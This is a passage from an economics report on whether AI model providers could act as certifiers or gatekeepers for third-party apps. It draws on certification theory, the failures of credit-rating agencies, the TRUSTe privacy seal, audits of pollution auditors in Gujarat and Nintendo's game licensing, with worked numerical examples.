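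In these examples, quality is fixed before the certifier arrives. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose it. The certifier then raises quality, because without one the price doesn't depend on quality and sellers have no reason to spend money on it. But sellers still supply less quality than they would if buyers could see it for themselves.

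A small example, made up for this report, shows where the shortfall comes from. Half the developers can build an app of quality q at a cost of q²/2, and the other half at twice that cost. If buyers could see quality, the efficient developers would build apps of quality 1 and the others would build apps of quality 1/2. If buyers instead rely on a certifier that can measure quality but doesn't know any developer's costs, the certifier's most profitable offer is a choice of two certificates, one for quality 1 at a fee of 4/9 and one for quality 1/3 at a fee of 2/9.

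The certifier lowers the second standard from 1/2 to 1/3 to deter efficient developers from choosing it. If that certificate were more attractive, the certifier would have to discount the expensive one to keep them from switching. Average quality is 2/3, compared with 0 without a certifier and 3/4 if buyers could observe quality themselves, so a profit-seeking certifier still provides most of the benefit.

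This works only if the certifier commits to its standard before developers decide how much to invest, a condition that Dranove and Jin also stress. Providers' current rules meet this condition poorly. Anthropic's audits of products used by minors have no published pass mark, so a toymaker can't know how good its age check needs to be. Publishing one would help, and it needn't be elaborate. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) finds that, under standard assumptions, simple pass/fail rules motivate producers best.

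### When a bribe is worth more than a reputation

A certifier that has chosen a good standard may still lie about who meets it. Strausz studies when fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In his model a new seller arrives in each period with one product, whose quality is again anywhere from 0 to 1. An honest certifier charges a fee p, spends c on the examination and announces the exact quality. Only sellers whose quality is above 2p pay the fee, so an honest certifier's average profit per period is H = (1 − 2p)(p − c).

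The certifier can instead offer to announce the top grade in return for a bribe. Products without a certificate have qualities between 0 and 2p, so they sell for the average, p. A falsely certified product sells for 1, so the seller of a weak product will pay up to 1 − p for a false certificate. Bribes can be awkward to pass on, and the certifier can use only a share λ of the money, so the best bribe is worth B = λ(1 − p) to it. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product and never trust that certifier again.

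Let δ be what a dollar in the next period is worth to the certifier today. All its future honest profits are then worth δH/(1 − δ), and it stays honest only if this is at least as much as the best bribe. Rearranged, this is Strausz's condition:

δ ≥ B / (B + H) = λ(1 − p) / (λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c))

For example, suppose examinations cost nothing (c = 0), the certifier gets the full value of the bribe (λ = 1), and the fee is 1/4. The honest profit is then 1/8 per period, and the best bribe is 3/4, six times as much. The certifier stays honest if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If δ is 0.9, its future profits are worth 1.125 and it refuses the bribe. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only 0.5 and it takes the bribe.

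Strausz concludes that an honest certifier may have to charge more than the ordinary monopoly fee. A higher fee leads more sellers to go without a certificate, which raises the price of uncertified products and makes a false certificate worth less to a weak seller. The effect is tiny in the numerical version, where raising the fee from 0.25 to 0.29 lowers the δ needed for honest certification only from 0.857 to 0.854.

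The other conclusion is that honesty is easier for a monopolist. If two certifiers share the market equally, each has half as much future profit to lose, while the bribe stays the same. In the numerical version, the necessary δ rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. Lizzeri found, however, that competition can lead certifiers to reveal more information, so a regulator who wanted several competing certifiers might get more detailed reports but have less reason to believe them.

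Strausz assumes that buyers always find out when a certificate is false. If they find out only some of the time, the certifier weighs the bribe against only that fraction of its future profits. At a δ of 0.9, buyers would have to detect at least two-thirds of false certificates to keep the certifier honest. That rate looks hard to reach for AI apps, where a child may hear one bad answer in a private conversation and nobody else learns of it. Some customers may also want a certifier with a reputation for leniency, as Dranove and Jin note of drivers who need their cars to pass a smog test.

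A model provider that approved apps for free, as a by-product of selling access, would be in a worse position than Strausz's certifier. It would earn nothing from certification, so H would be zero or negative, and it would have no certification income to lose. A developer would not need to offer a bribe, because its ordinary payments for using the model are legal and would stop if the provider rejected the app. The provider's only reason to be honest would be concern for the rest of its business.

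One remedy would be to charge enough for certification to make it profitable. Another might be a law requiring every app to have a certificate, but *Intermediaries, Credibility and Incentives to Collude* (Peyrache and Quesada, 2011) finds that mandatory certification makes collusion more likely. Under a voluntary scheme, the certifier's fee keeps many weak sellers away. If the law requires all of them to seek certification, the certifier has more customers who would rather pay for a false certificate.

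### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

A provider that certifies nothing can still stop an app by cutting off its access to the model. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines when the law should hold such a party liable for misconduct it could have disrupted by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases. He treats this liability as a supplement to penalties on the wrongdoers, so it makes sense to ask first whether those penalties fall short. Huang, in a dissertation on gatekeeper liability, summarizes Kraakman's conditions for a suitable gatekeeper as efficacy, cost and incentive.

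Direct penalties often do too little to deter small developers. A one-person toy business can't pay $20 million in damages, so the threat of such a lawsuit deters it no more than a threat to take everything it owns. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies that deploy AI are often smaller and less technically capable than those that train it, although they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The argument is much weaker for a bank or a large toymaker, which can pay for the harm it does.

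**Can the provider stop the misconduct?** Kraakman's later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), says that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around an honest gatekeeper. Providers do poorly on this test when an app needs only ordinary abilities, because the developer can switch to another model, as FoloToy could. They have more power over an app that needs abilities only the newest models have, until a competitor catches up.

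A provider can check text automatically and cheaply, but checking a whole product is expensive because the developer holds much of the necessary knowledge. The provider could ask the developer for it, but would then be relying on the party it is supposed to check. Even a good review rejects some sound products, which hurts their developers and users.

A gatekeeper with its own reasons to stop misconduct needs less supervision. For instance, an auditor who misses fraud may lose future clients. An AI model provider can suffer similarly if the press connects its name with a harmful toy that uses its model, but it also loses a paying customer each time it suspends one. If the provider's own reasons to act are too weak, the law can add to them by making the provider liable.

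Liability has side effects that depend on its design. Kraakman's survey describes research by Jennifer Arlen, who showed that a company may monitor less if what it finds can be used against it. An AI provider might prefer to keep its logs only briefly for the same reason. Huang describes how banks that are liable for money laundering each try to be a little stricter than their rivals, so that criminals take their business elsewhere. This competition to be strict, rather than lenient, can go too far, as when banks abandon whole countries and leave honest people without accounts. Providers might likewise refuse all children's apps, including the good ones. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if it helps to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to establish.

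### The price of suspending a customer

Suppose a provider makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer, but would lose $20 million in damages and business if someone were harmed by the developer's app and traced the harm to the provider's model. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentive.

| Yearly chance of traced harm | Expected loss | Profit from the customer | Keeping the customer |
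|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $300,000 | gains $100,000 |
| 1.5% | $300,000 | $300,000 | breaks even |
| 3% | $600,000 | $300,000 | loses $300,000 |

The chance in the table is the chance that harm happens and someone traces it to the provider. Suppose an app has a 3% chance of causing serria harm each year, but outsiders would trace only one case in three to the provider. The provider then faces a 1% risk and keeps the customer, although users still face a 3% risk. Anything that hides whose model is in a product, such as an intermediary or a vague label, therefore makes suspension less likely.

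The provider's decision to suspend a developer depends as much on the size of the customer as on the danger of the app. If the developer brought the provider only $3,000 a year, the provider would do better to suspend it at any risk above 0.015%. A small toymaker could lose access on a slight suspicion, while a large customer with a far more dangerous product kept it. This is the worry behind Landymore's question about Mattel.

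The same arithmetic gives the most a provider would spend on reviewing a customer. Suppose it thinks the $300,000 customer is equally likely to carry a 1% risk or a 3% risk. The average is 2%, so without more information it suspends the customer. A perfect review would let it keep the customer half the time and gain $100,000 when it does, so a review is worth at most $50,000. For the $3,000 customer, no review could be worth more than $3,000 a year. A provider acting only on these incentives would inspect its largest customers and leave the thousands of small ones to automatic systems, even though the small ones may be less able to manage the risks.

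### What happens when the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose a provider reviews 10,000 apps, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. The review catches 80% of the unsafe apps and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe apps | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Sound apps | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| All apps | 9,350 | 650 | 10,000 |

The review reduces the unsafe share from 2% of all apps to about 0.4% of the approved ones. But it also refuses about three sound apps for every unsafe one, because sound apps are so much more common. That trade-off may well be worthwhile for a toddler's toy, but it probably isn't for recipe apps. Console makers and app stores have long weighed the quality of what they admit against its variety.

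If a second provider runs an equally good review with independent mistakes, and every refused developer applies there, the number of unsafe apps approved by at least one provider rises from 40 to 72. The number of sound apps refused by both falls from 490 to about 25. With five such providers, 134 of the 200 unsafe apps would be approved by at least one. The freedom to try elsewhere therefore protects honest developers from a bad decision but also undoes much of the review's benefit. Providers could recover some of that benefit by telling each other why they refused an app, though they would then share each other's mistakes too.

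The example assumes that unsafe apps are no better prepared for review than sound ones, which favors the reviewer. A developer who intends harm can study what reviewers look for and pass more often than a careless developer. Fees and paperwork won't necessarily deter such a developer, who may value approval more than an honest developer does.

### Where the models fit badly

The certifier in Lizzeri's model charges a flat fee for certificates, whereas a model provider charges for usage, so its income from an app grows with every conversation. If an unsafe app holds its users' attention for longer than a safer one, the provider earns more from it, which is a worse incentive than a flat fee creates. But a certificate that users trusted might increase use of all approved apps, and the provider would then profit from certification without charging for it. No provider has tested this, since none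 offers such a certificate.

A provider would also be partly judging its own work. When a toy tells a child where to find the knives, the fault may lie in the toymaker's instructions, in the model, or in how the two interact. A provider that published an honest report on such a toy might reveal a weakness in its own model to all its other customers. The economists don't deal with this conflict because the certifiers in their theory have no part in making the product.

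Their sellers also bring a finished product, whose quality stays the same after the certifier examines it. An AI app can change afterwards, as Kumma did, and the provider can cause the change by replacing the app's model. A new version of the model might fix a fault in thousands of apps at once, which no rating agency can do for the bonds it rates. It might also break an app that had passed its test the week before, even if the developer changed nothing. A certificate for such an app would have to name the model version used in the test, and the provider would have to keep that version running or test the app again.

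## Credit ratings and web trust seals: certifiers paid by those they judge

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, for a debt already in default, and investors call everything below the BBB grades junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. They once sold their ratings to investors, but since the early 1970s they have mostly charged the issuers, the companies or banks whose securities they grade. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings they had bought.

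In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of the value of most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500. Rating a $500 million bond could therefore earn S&P up to $212,500. Issuers have good reason to pay, because regulators restrict many insurers and pension funds to bonds rated BBB or better.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of mortgages and sells the right to the repayments in layers, called tranches. Investors in the top $80 million get their money first, so they lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $20 million. An agency might rate that tranche AAA even if many borrowers are poor risks. Banks also pooled tranches from many such deals and divided the new pool into tranches to create a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. For both kinds of security, much of the rating agency's work was deciding how large the AAA tranche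 could be.

The bank designed the deal, and it could run the agencies' own software beforehand to see what rating a design would probably get. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the bank then sent its plans to one or more agencies, whose analysts assessed the deal and sometimes debated the assumptions with the bankers. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Investors never saw the rating the bank had turned down.

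Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a CDO rating team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted (quoted in Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*). Shopping for ratings was harder with ordinary corporate bonds, because an agency could rate those from public accounts even if the issuer refused to pay. With a mortgage deal, the bank could withhold the data an agency needed.

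The agencies did not check the loan data that deal sponsors gave them, and no rule required them to. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found this when they examined all three agencies, as Gallagher (2009) told Congress in *Reforming Credit Rating Agencies*. The staff also found that analysts appeared to know about their firm's business interest in a deal, and that some took part in discussing fees. At one agency, the internal audit of mortgage ratings was a one-page checklist. The SEC staff's report, as quoted in SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, adds that the banks had substantial influence over which agencies got the work.

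### The downgrades after 2007

Senator Carl Levin, who led a Senate investigation of the rating agencies, reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that 93 percent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had since fallen to junk, as had 91 percent of those issued in 2007. The expected loss on an AAA investment had historically been below 0.05 percent. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA.

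A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, and some downgraded securities never lost money. The scale of the failure also does not prove that payment by issuers caused it. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of mortgage, many borrowers' applications contained false information, and house prices stopped rising. An honest agency with the same data would also have made serious mistakes.

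However, Levin's investigators found evidence that money affected the work. The three agencies' revenues doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly because of complex securities like these. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of the rating model was late because staff had to "massage" the numbers "to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that predicted far more defaults on risky mortgages, but it did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same with its own improved model. An AI provider that certified apps would likewise have to decide whether to retest approved apps whenever it wrote a tougher test, and retesting would mean telling existing customers that their apps no longer passed.

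### What changed when issuers began to pay

Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. The four-year gap allows a cleaner test of whether ratings depend on who pays. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

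The increase was small, averaging about a fifth of a rating category. In their 2011 research summary, Jiang and colleagues estimate that it saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. But S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If AI providers relaxed their standards in the same way, an outsider would learn little from how they treated an average developer and would have to compare how they treated large and small customers with similar products.

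Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that the higher grades reflect better information. He finds that after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies that investors paid. Companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings also went on to earn higher profits. He attributes this to issuers telling a paid agency things they would not tell the public. Model providers have a similar advantage, because paying developers send them traffic that no outside tester sees. The two findings are compatible, since an agency could learn more from its customers and still rate them slightly too high.

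Investors who pay for ratings also have their own interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings leaned towards the positions that paying investors already held. The bias was smaller when a company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the rating.

### Fitch's growth and the effect of competition

Legislators and regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road transport.

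Becker and Milbourn found that S&P and Moody's gave higher grades in industries where their competitor Fitch had gained more market share. Their ratings in those industries also tracked bond prices less closely and predicted default less well. In one calculation, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

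Certifier shopping doesn't explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Those future profits are also why it is easier for the monopolist in Strausz's model to stay honest.

Later evidence weakens their case. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition but adjusted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. It may also matter who pays the new competitor. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang cite Xia's finding that the quality of S&P's corporate ratings improved when S&P faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors.

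*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014) argues that competition among rating agencies was working, if its purpose is to serve paying customers. Issuers paid for the ratings and wanted high ones.

### Overruling the model to match a rival

Griffin and Tang studied one large rating agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA. The actual share was higher in 84 percent of the adjusted cases, and on average the agency added 12.1 percentage points. The increase was largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, where analysts raised that share from 42.6 to 69.4 percent.

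An experienced manager or extra insurance can give analysts good reason to overrule the model on a CDO, but these factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, a link that the version published in 2012 reports too. In the 2009 version, Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments, and under the agency's stated default standards, the AAA tranches would have earned only BBB on average.

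Griffin, Nickerson and Tang then asked whether agencies were adjusting their ratings to keep up with each other. They obtained both Moody's and S&P's assumptions for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30 percent on average, yet they nearly always awarded the same AAA grade. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P awarded about 7 percent more than its own model allowed, and in the reverse case Moody's exceeded its model by 3.5 percent.

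This is worse for investors than simple ratings shopping. A second AAA rating is additional evidence that a security is safe if agencies keep to their standards, but it adds little if the stricter agency moves towards the laxer one. Investors accepted lower interest on tranches with two AAA ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with only one. Benmelech and Dlugosz had earlier found that securities with a single rating fared worse, but their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

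### The defence that reputation keeps agencies honest

Rating agencies replied that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. Becker and Milbourn quote Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, as saying that "reputational capital is more important". They also cite Covitz and Harrison, who studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

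Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro explain when that concern fails in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, a rating agency privately learns whether a security is good or bad, then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. Some investors account for the agency's incentives, while others trust the rating. The agency's reputation suffers if it rates a bad security as good and the security fails.

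Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can earn $300,000 by calling a weak security good and nothing by calling it bad. If it calls the security good and the security fails, the agency loses $2 million in business. If the chance of failure is 20 percent, the expected cost is $400,000 and the agency tells the truth. In a boom the chance may drop to 10 percent, so the expected cost is $200,000 and the agency inflates the rating. It will also inflate the rating at 20 percent if trusting investors pay so much for highly rated securities that the fee rises to $500,000.

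Competition makes this worse in the model because the issuer can choose to buy only the favourable ratings. An agency that honestly reports its doubts loses the sale, and investors never learn of them. In 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings and any final ratings they had not used, so that investors could see when an issuer might have shopped around for a better rating. A similar rule for AI products would require developers to disclose which providers had refused or suspended them.

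The theory fits the mortgage boom fairly well. Failures were rare while house prices rose, the securities were hard for buyers to judge, and fees were high. McDaniel told employees in 2007 that Moody's competitors "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and that "everything was investment grade". Covitz and Harrison's more reassuring results come from corporate bonds, which investors could judge using the companies' published accounts.

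### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

Even a certifier that doesn't inflate grades can mislead people if it checks too little and untrustworthy applicants are more likely to apply. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to visitors. Economist Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared certified and uncertified sites using results from SiteAdvisor. That company's automated testers downloaded programs from websites and gave each site a unique email address to see whether spam followed. By this measure, about 5.4 percent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of uncertified sites.

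Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, whereas a site that plans to send spam gains more from looking respectable. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 sites are bad, and that 4.5 percent of bad sites want a seal but only 2 percent of good ones do. If the certifier accepts every applicant, about 11 bad sites and 195 good ones get the seal, so just over 5 percent of certified sites are bad. If it rejects four in five of the bad applicants, the figure falls to about 1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of all sites.

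SiteAdvisor tested for spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe mainly certified sites' privacy practices. A site could disclose an unpleasant practice and still qualify for TRUSTe's seal. Large commercial sites also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but Edelman found that the difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau, which screened applicants more strictly, showed no such pattern.

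In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that from 2006 to 2013 TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

An AI provider that required only a form and a fee for its safety seal could attract the same kind of applicant. An unknown toy brand with a poor safety record would want the seal much more than a famous publisher, whose reading app would hardly need it.

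### Changing how pollution auditors are paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, about half of them randomly assigned to the new arrangement.

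Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

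Plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. This is stronger evidence than the rating studies offer, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Auditors could also measure pollution with instruments and compare it with a legal limit, and the regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. Testers have no comparable limit for judging whether a toy bear's conversation suits a five-year-old.

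### What an AI provider's income depends on

An AI provider has the same basic conflict of interest as the rating agencies, because the developer whose app it would judge is its customer, although the developer pays it in a different way.

| Certifier | Who pays | When it earns | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency | Issuer | Mostly when it first rates the security | The fee, and perhaps the bank's next deals |
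| TRUSTe | Certified website | Each year | The yearly fee |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | Audited plant | At each audit | The fee, and perhaps future audits |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Central pool | At each audit | Nothing |
| AI provider | Developer | Whenever people use the app | All later income from the app |

A rating agency can downgrade a bond and keep most of its fee, while a provider that suspends an app gives up all the profit from its later use. If an app earns the provider $10,000 of profit a month, suspending it a month after launch loses the provider $110,000 over the rest of the first year. Refusing the app before launch gives up just as much future profit, but the provider has no established income to protect and no working product to break. Providers should therefore find it easier to be strict before launch, yet they now do nearly all of their checking afterwards.

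Much of a provider's income also tends to come from its largest customers. In 2009, the SEC proposed that firms applying for official recognition as rating agencies publish the share of their revenue from their 20 largest customers. AI providers could publish the same figure for their APIs, so that outsiders could at least see how much a provider stood to lose by offending a few developers.

A provider's reputation also suffers somewhat when an app fails, if people find out whose model it uses. But a rating agency has more to lose, because it sells little besides its judgment and puts its name on every rating. Developers choose a provider mainly for what its models can do and how much they cost, and few would leave because it had approved an unsafe app.

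Some apps also attract more publicity than others. Journalists are likely to write about a popular children's app, but a bank's loan-screening system could wrongly reject thousands of people without any press coverage. A provider guided by its own interests would watch the children's app more closely, even if the loan system did more harm.

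## Nintendo's licensing of games and the independent age ratings that followed

When Nintendo launched the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) in North America in 1985, each console contained a chip that rejected any cartridge Nintendo had not approved. This gave Nintendo a power that bond rating agencies lack, since they can't stop a bank from selling a bond they rate poorly. Nintendo also put a seal of quality on the games it approved. An AI provider that certified apps would be in a similar position, since it would supply the technology a product needs, take a share of the income and vouch for the product to the public.

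### Did bad games cause the crash of 1983?

Until 1979, console makers published all the games for their own machines. That year four designers left Atari, the largest console maker, and founded Activision to sell games for Atari's console. Atari sued, and Activision agreed to pay royalties in a 1982 settlement. By then other companies were rushing to sell games for the console too, and the number on sale grew from about 100 in June 1982 to more than 400 in December.

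North American sales of home video games peaked at about $3.2 billion a year, then fell about 97 percent, to roughly $100 million in 1985. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (Madanamootoo, 2026) dates the peak to 1982, while other accounts put it in 1983.

The usual explanation for the video game crash is that a flood of bad games drove customers away. The Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash* says that for every good outside developer, scores of others rushed out poorly designed games. Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, blamed Atari for giving outside developers too much freedom.

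Alex Smith, a historian who has interviewed many of the executives involved, disagrees. In *Ep. 14* of the Video Game History Foundation's podcast, he argues that companies would still have made twice as many cartridges as people wanted even if every game had been brilliant. Activision expected the whole market to buy about 60 million cartridges in 1982. Atari alone made roughly that many, and at least 50 other companies made one or two million each.

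Smith traces much of the surplus to ordering. Cartridges were scarce in 1980 and 1981, so a distributor that wanted 200,000 copies would order 400,000 and expect to get half. Stilphen, in *The Great Market Crash*, adds that Atari made distributors order for all of 1982 in advance. Smith says Atari also failed to match payments to orders, so it couldn't tell which customers already had a lot of unsold stock.

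After Christmas 1982, shops sold off surplus games for $5 or less each, while new games cost $35 to $40. Most players were children whose parents bought the games. A parent who couldn't tell a good game from a bad one had little reason to pay full price, so the makers of good games lost sales too. Poor quality mattered mainly because there were so many unsold games.

Smith accepts that Atari also lost some trust because of disappointing games, but the games he blames most were Atari's own. Its version of *Pac-Man* sold nearly 8 million copies in 1982 but was a poor imitation of the arcade game. Atari's *E.T.* took about five weeks to make, according to Madanamootoo, and in 1983 its returns exceeded its sales by 600,000 copies. Screening outside developers would not have stopped either game.

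Home computers also contributed to the crash, because they had become as cheap as consoles and could play games too. In October 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out* attributed the companies' losses to boredom. But oversupply looks like the main cause, which suggests that limiting the number of cartridges would have done more to prevent the crash than reviewing their quality.

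### How Nintendo's system worked

Nintendo's lock was a program called 10NES, which ran on one chip in the console and another in each authorised cartridge. The console ran a game only if its chip received a coded message from the cartridge's chip. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), a US appeals court ruling, describes the mechanism and the accompanying licence.

A licensed publisher gave its finished game to Nintendo, which made the cartridges, added the chip and sold them back to the publisher to sell to shops. Mailland's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* explains that making the cartridges itself helped Nintendo keep the code secret. It also let Nintendo control how many copies of each game existed, which nobody had managed to do in 1982.

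The licence limited each publisher to five new NES games a year. The publisher could not offer a game on any other console or home computer for two years after the game first went on sale. Nintendo also restricted violence and religious themes in games.

Nintendo used the seal to tell shoppers that it had approved the game and that the game met a consistent standard. But every licensed game carried the same seal, so shoppers couldn't use it to choose between them, and it wasn't an age rating. It mainly distinguished licensed games from unlicensed ones, most of which the chip would have rejected anyway.

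AI providers have weaker versions of some of these controls and lack others altogether.

| Nintendo's control | Nearest equivalent at an AI provider |
|---|---|
| A chip rejects unlicensed games | The provider can revoke an API key |
| Nintendo makes every cartridge | The provider runs the model, and the developer controls the rest of the app |
| Five new games per publisher a year | None |
| Two years' exclusivity | None, and an app can use several providers' models |
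| Content rules, applied before release | A usage policy, enforced mostly after launch |
| A seal on the box | None |

### What the five-game limit did to publishers

A limit on the number of games can make a publisher spend more on each one. Suppose a publisher has $1 million to spend. A quick game costs $100,000 to make and earns a profit of $60,000, while a careful one costs $200,000 and earns a profit of $100,000. Without a limit, the publisher makes ten quick games and earns $600,000, compared with $500,000 from five careful ones. If it may release only five games, quick ones would earn $300,000, so it makes careful ones instead.

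It is uncertain how far publishers behaved like this. Some just wanted to release more games. Konami published more than ten a year in Japan, and in 1988 it set up a second American label, Ultra Games, which let it release ten a year in the United States. In the example, a second label would let the publisher go back to making ten quick games. An AI provider that limited the number of apps per account would have the same problem, since a developer could open another account.

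The licence also made publishers depend on Nintendo. By the end of the 1980s, Nintendo had about 80 percent of the American video game market, and a publisher that lost its licence could not simply move its recent games to a rival console. Licensed publishers also relied on Nintendo's factories, because they couldn't have their NES cartridges made elsewhere. During a shortage of memory chips in the late 1980s, the Los Angeles Times reported that Nintendo had delayed some new games, while Sega and Atari were less affected because they mostly used other chips.

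The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc* notes that the lockout program allowed Nintendo to charge licensing fees. This gave Nintendo a stake in each game's sales, much as an AI provider earns more when people use an app more. But Nintendo also sold the console, so a bad game could put a family off buying more Nintendo games. A family with a bad AI toy may never learn which provider's model it uses.

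### When a platform gains by turning developers away

Console makers refuse some developers who are willing to pay their royalties, as Apple does with some iPhone apps. In *Quantity vs. Quality and Exclusion by Two-Sided Platforms*, Hagiu (2009) tries to explain why in terms of a trade-off between quantity and quality.

Suppose 10 million households own a console, and 100 games are on sale for it, each selling 100,000 copies. Sixty games are worth $50 to a player and forty are worth $10, but shoppers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average, $34. Total sales are $340 million. If the console maker excludes the forty weak games, the others sell for $50 each, but total sales fall to $300 million. A console maker that earns a fixed share of sales therefore loses money by excluding weak games, unless more people buy the console because its games are better. If each game's sales grow in line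 with the number of owners, the console maker needs about 11.3 million owners to make up the loss.

Nintendo could hope to gain from excluding weak games because people bought its console for the games. An AI provider has less to gain from excluding weak apps. Few parents, for example, choose a tutoring app because of the other apps that run on the same model.

Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda (2011), in *When Does a Platform Create Value by Limiting Choice?*, give a reason for limits that has nothing to do with quality. In their model all games are equally good. Players like variety, but they also enjoy a game more when others play it, since they can swap tips and strategies. If N players each divide X hours equally among the same Q games, each player's benefit is:

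U = X·Q^(R−1) + α(N−1)X²/Q − pQ

R measures the taste for variety, α measures the pleasure of playing the same games as others, and p is the price of a game. In an example with two friends who have 10 hours each, R is 1.5, α is 0.1 and p is 2. If they buy one game and both play it, each gets a benefit of 18. If they buy the same six games, each gets only about 14, because they spend less time on each game and pay for six.

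They can still get stuck playing six games each, because if one friend cuts back to a single game while the other keeps all six, the first friend's benefit drops to about 10. If they play six games each but choose different ones, their benefit is about 12.5, which is even worse than playing the same six. A console maker that offered fewer games would help them settle on the same ones. This reason for a limit applies to few AI apps, because a child gains little from using the same tutoring app as a friend.

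Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda also describe a model by Zhao that does address quality. In this model, developers spend too little on quality when buyers can't judge it well, and limiting each developer's output can help. But the platform gains nothing from limiting the number of developers. The theory therefore supports Nintendo's five-game rule better than its limit on how many companies could publish for the NES.

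### Did the rules make the games better?

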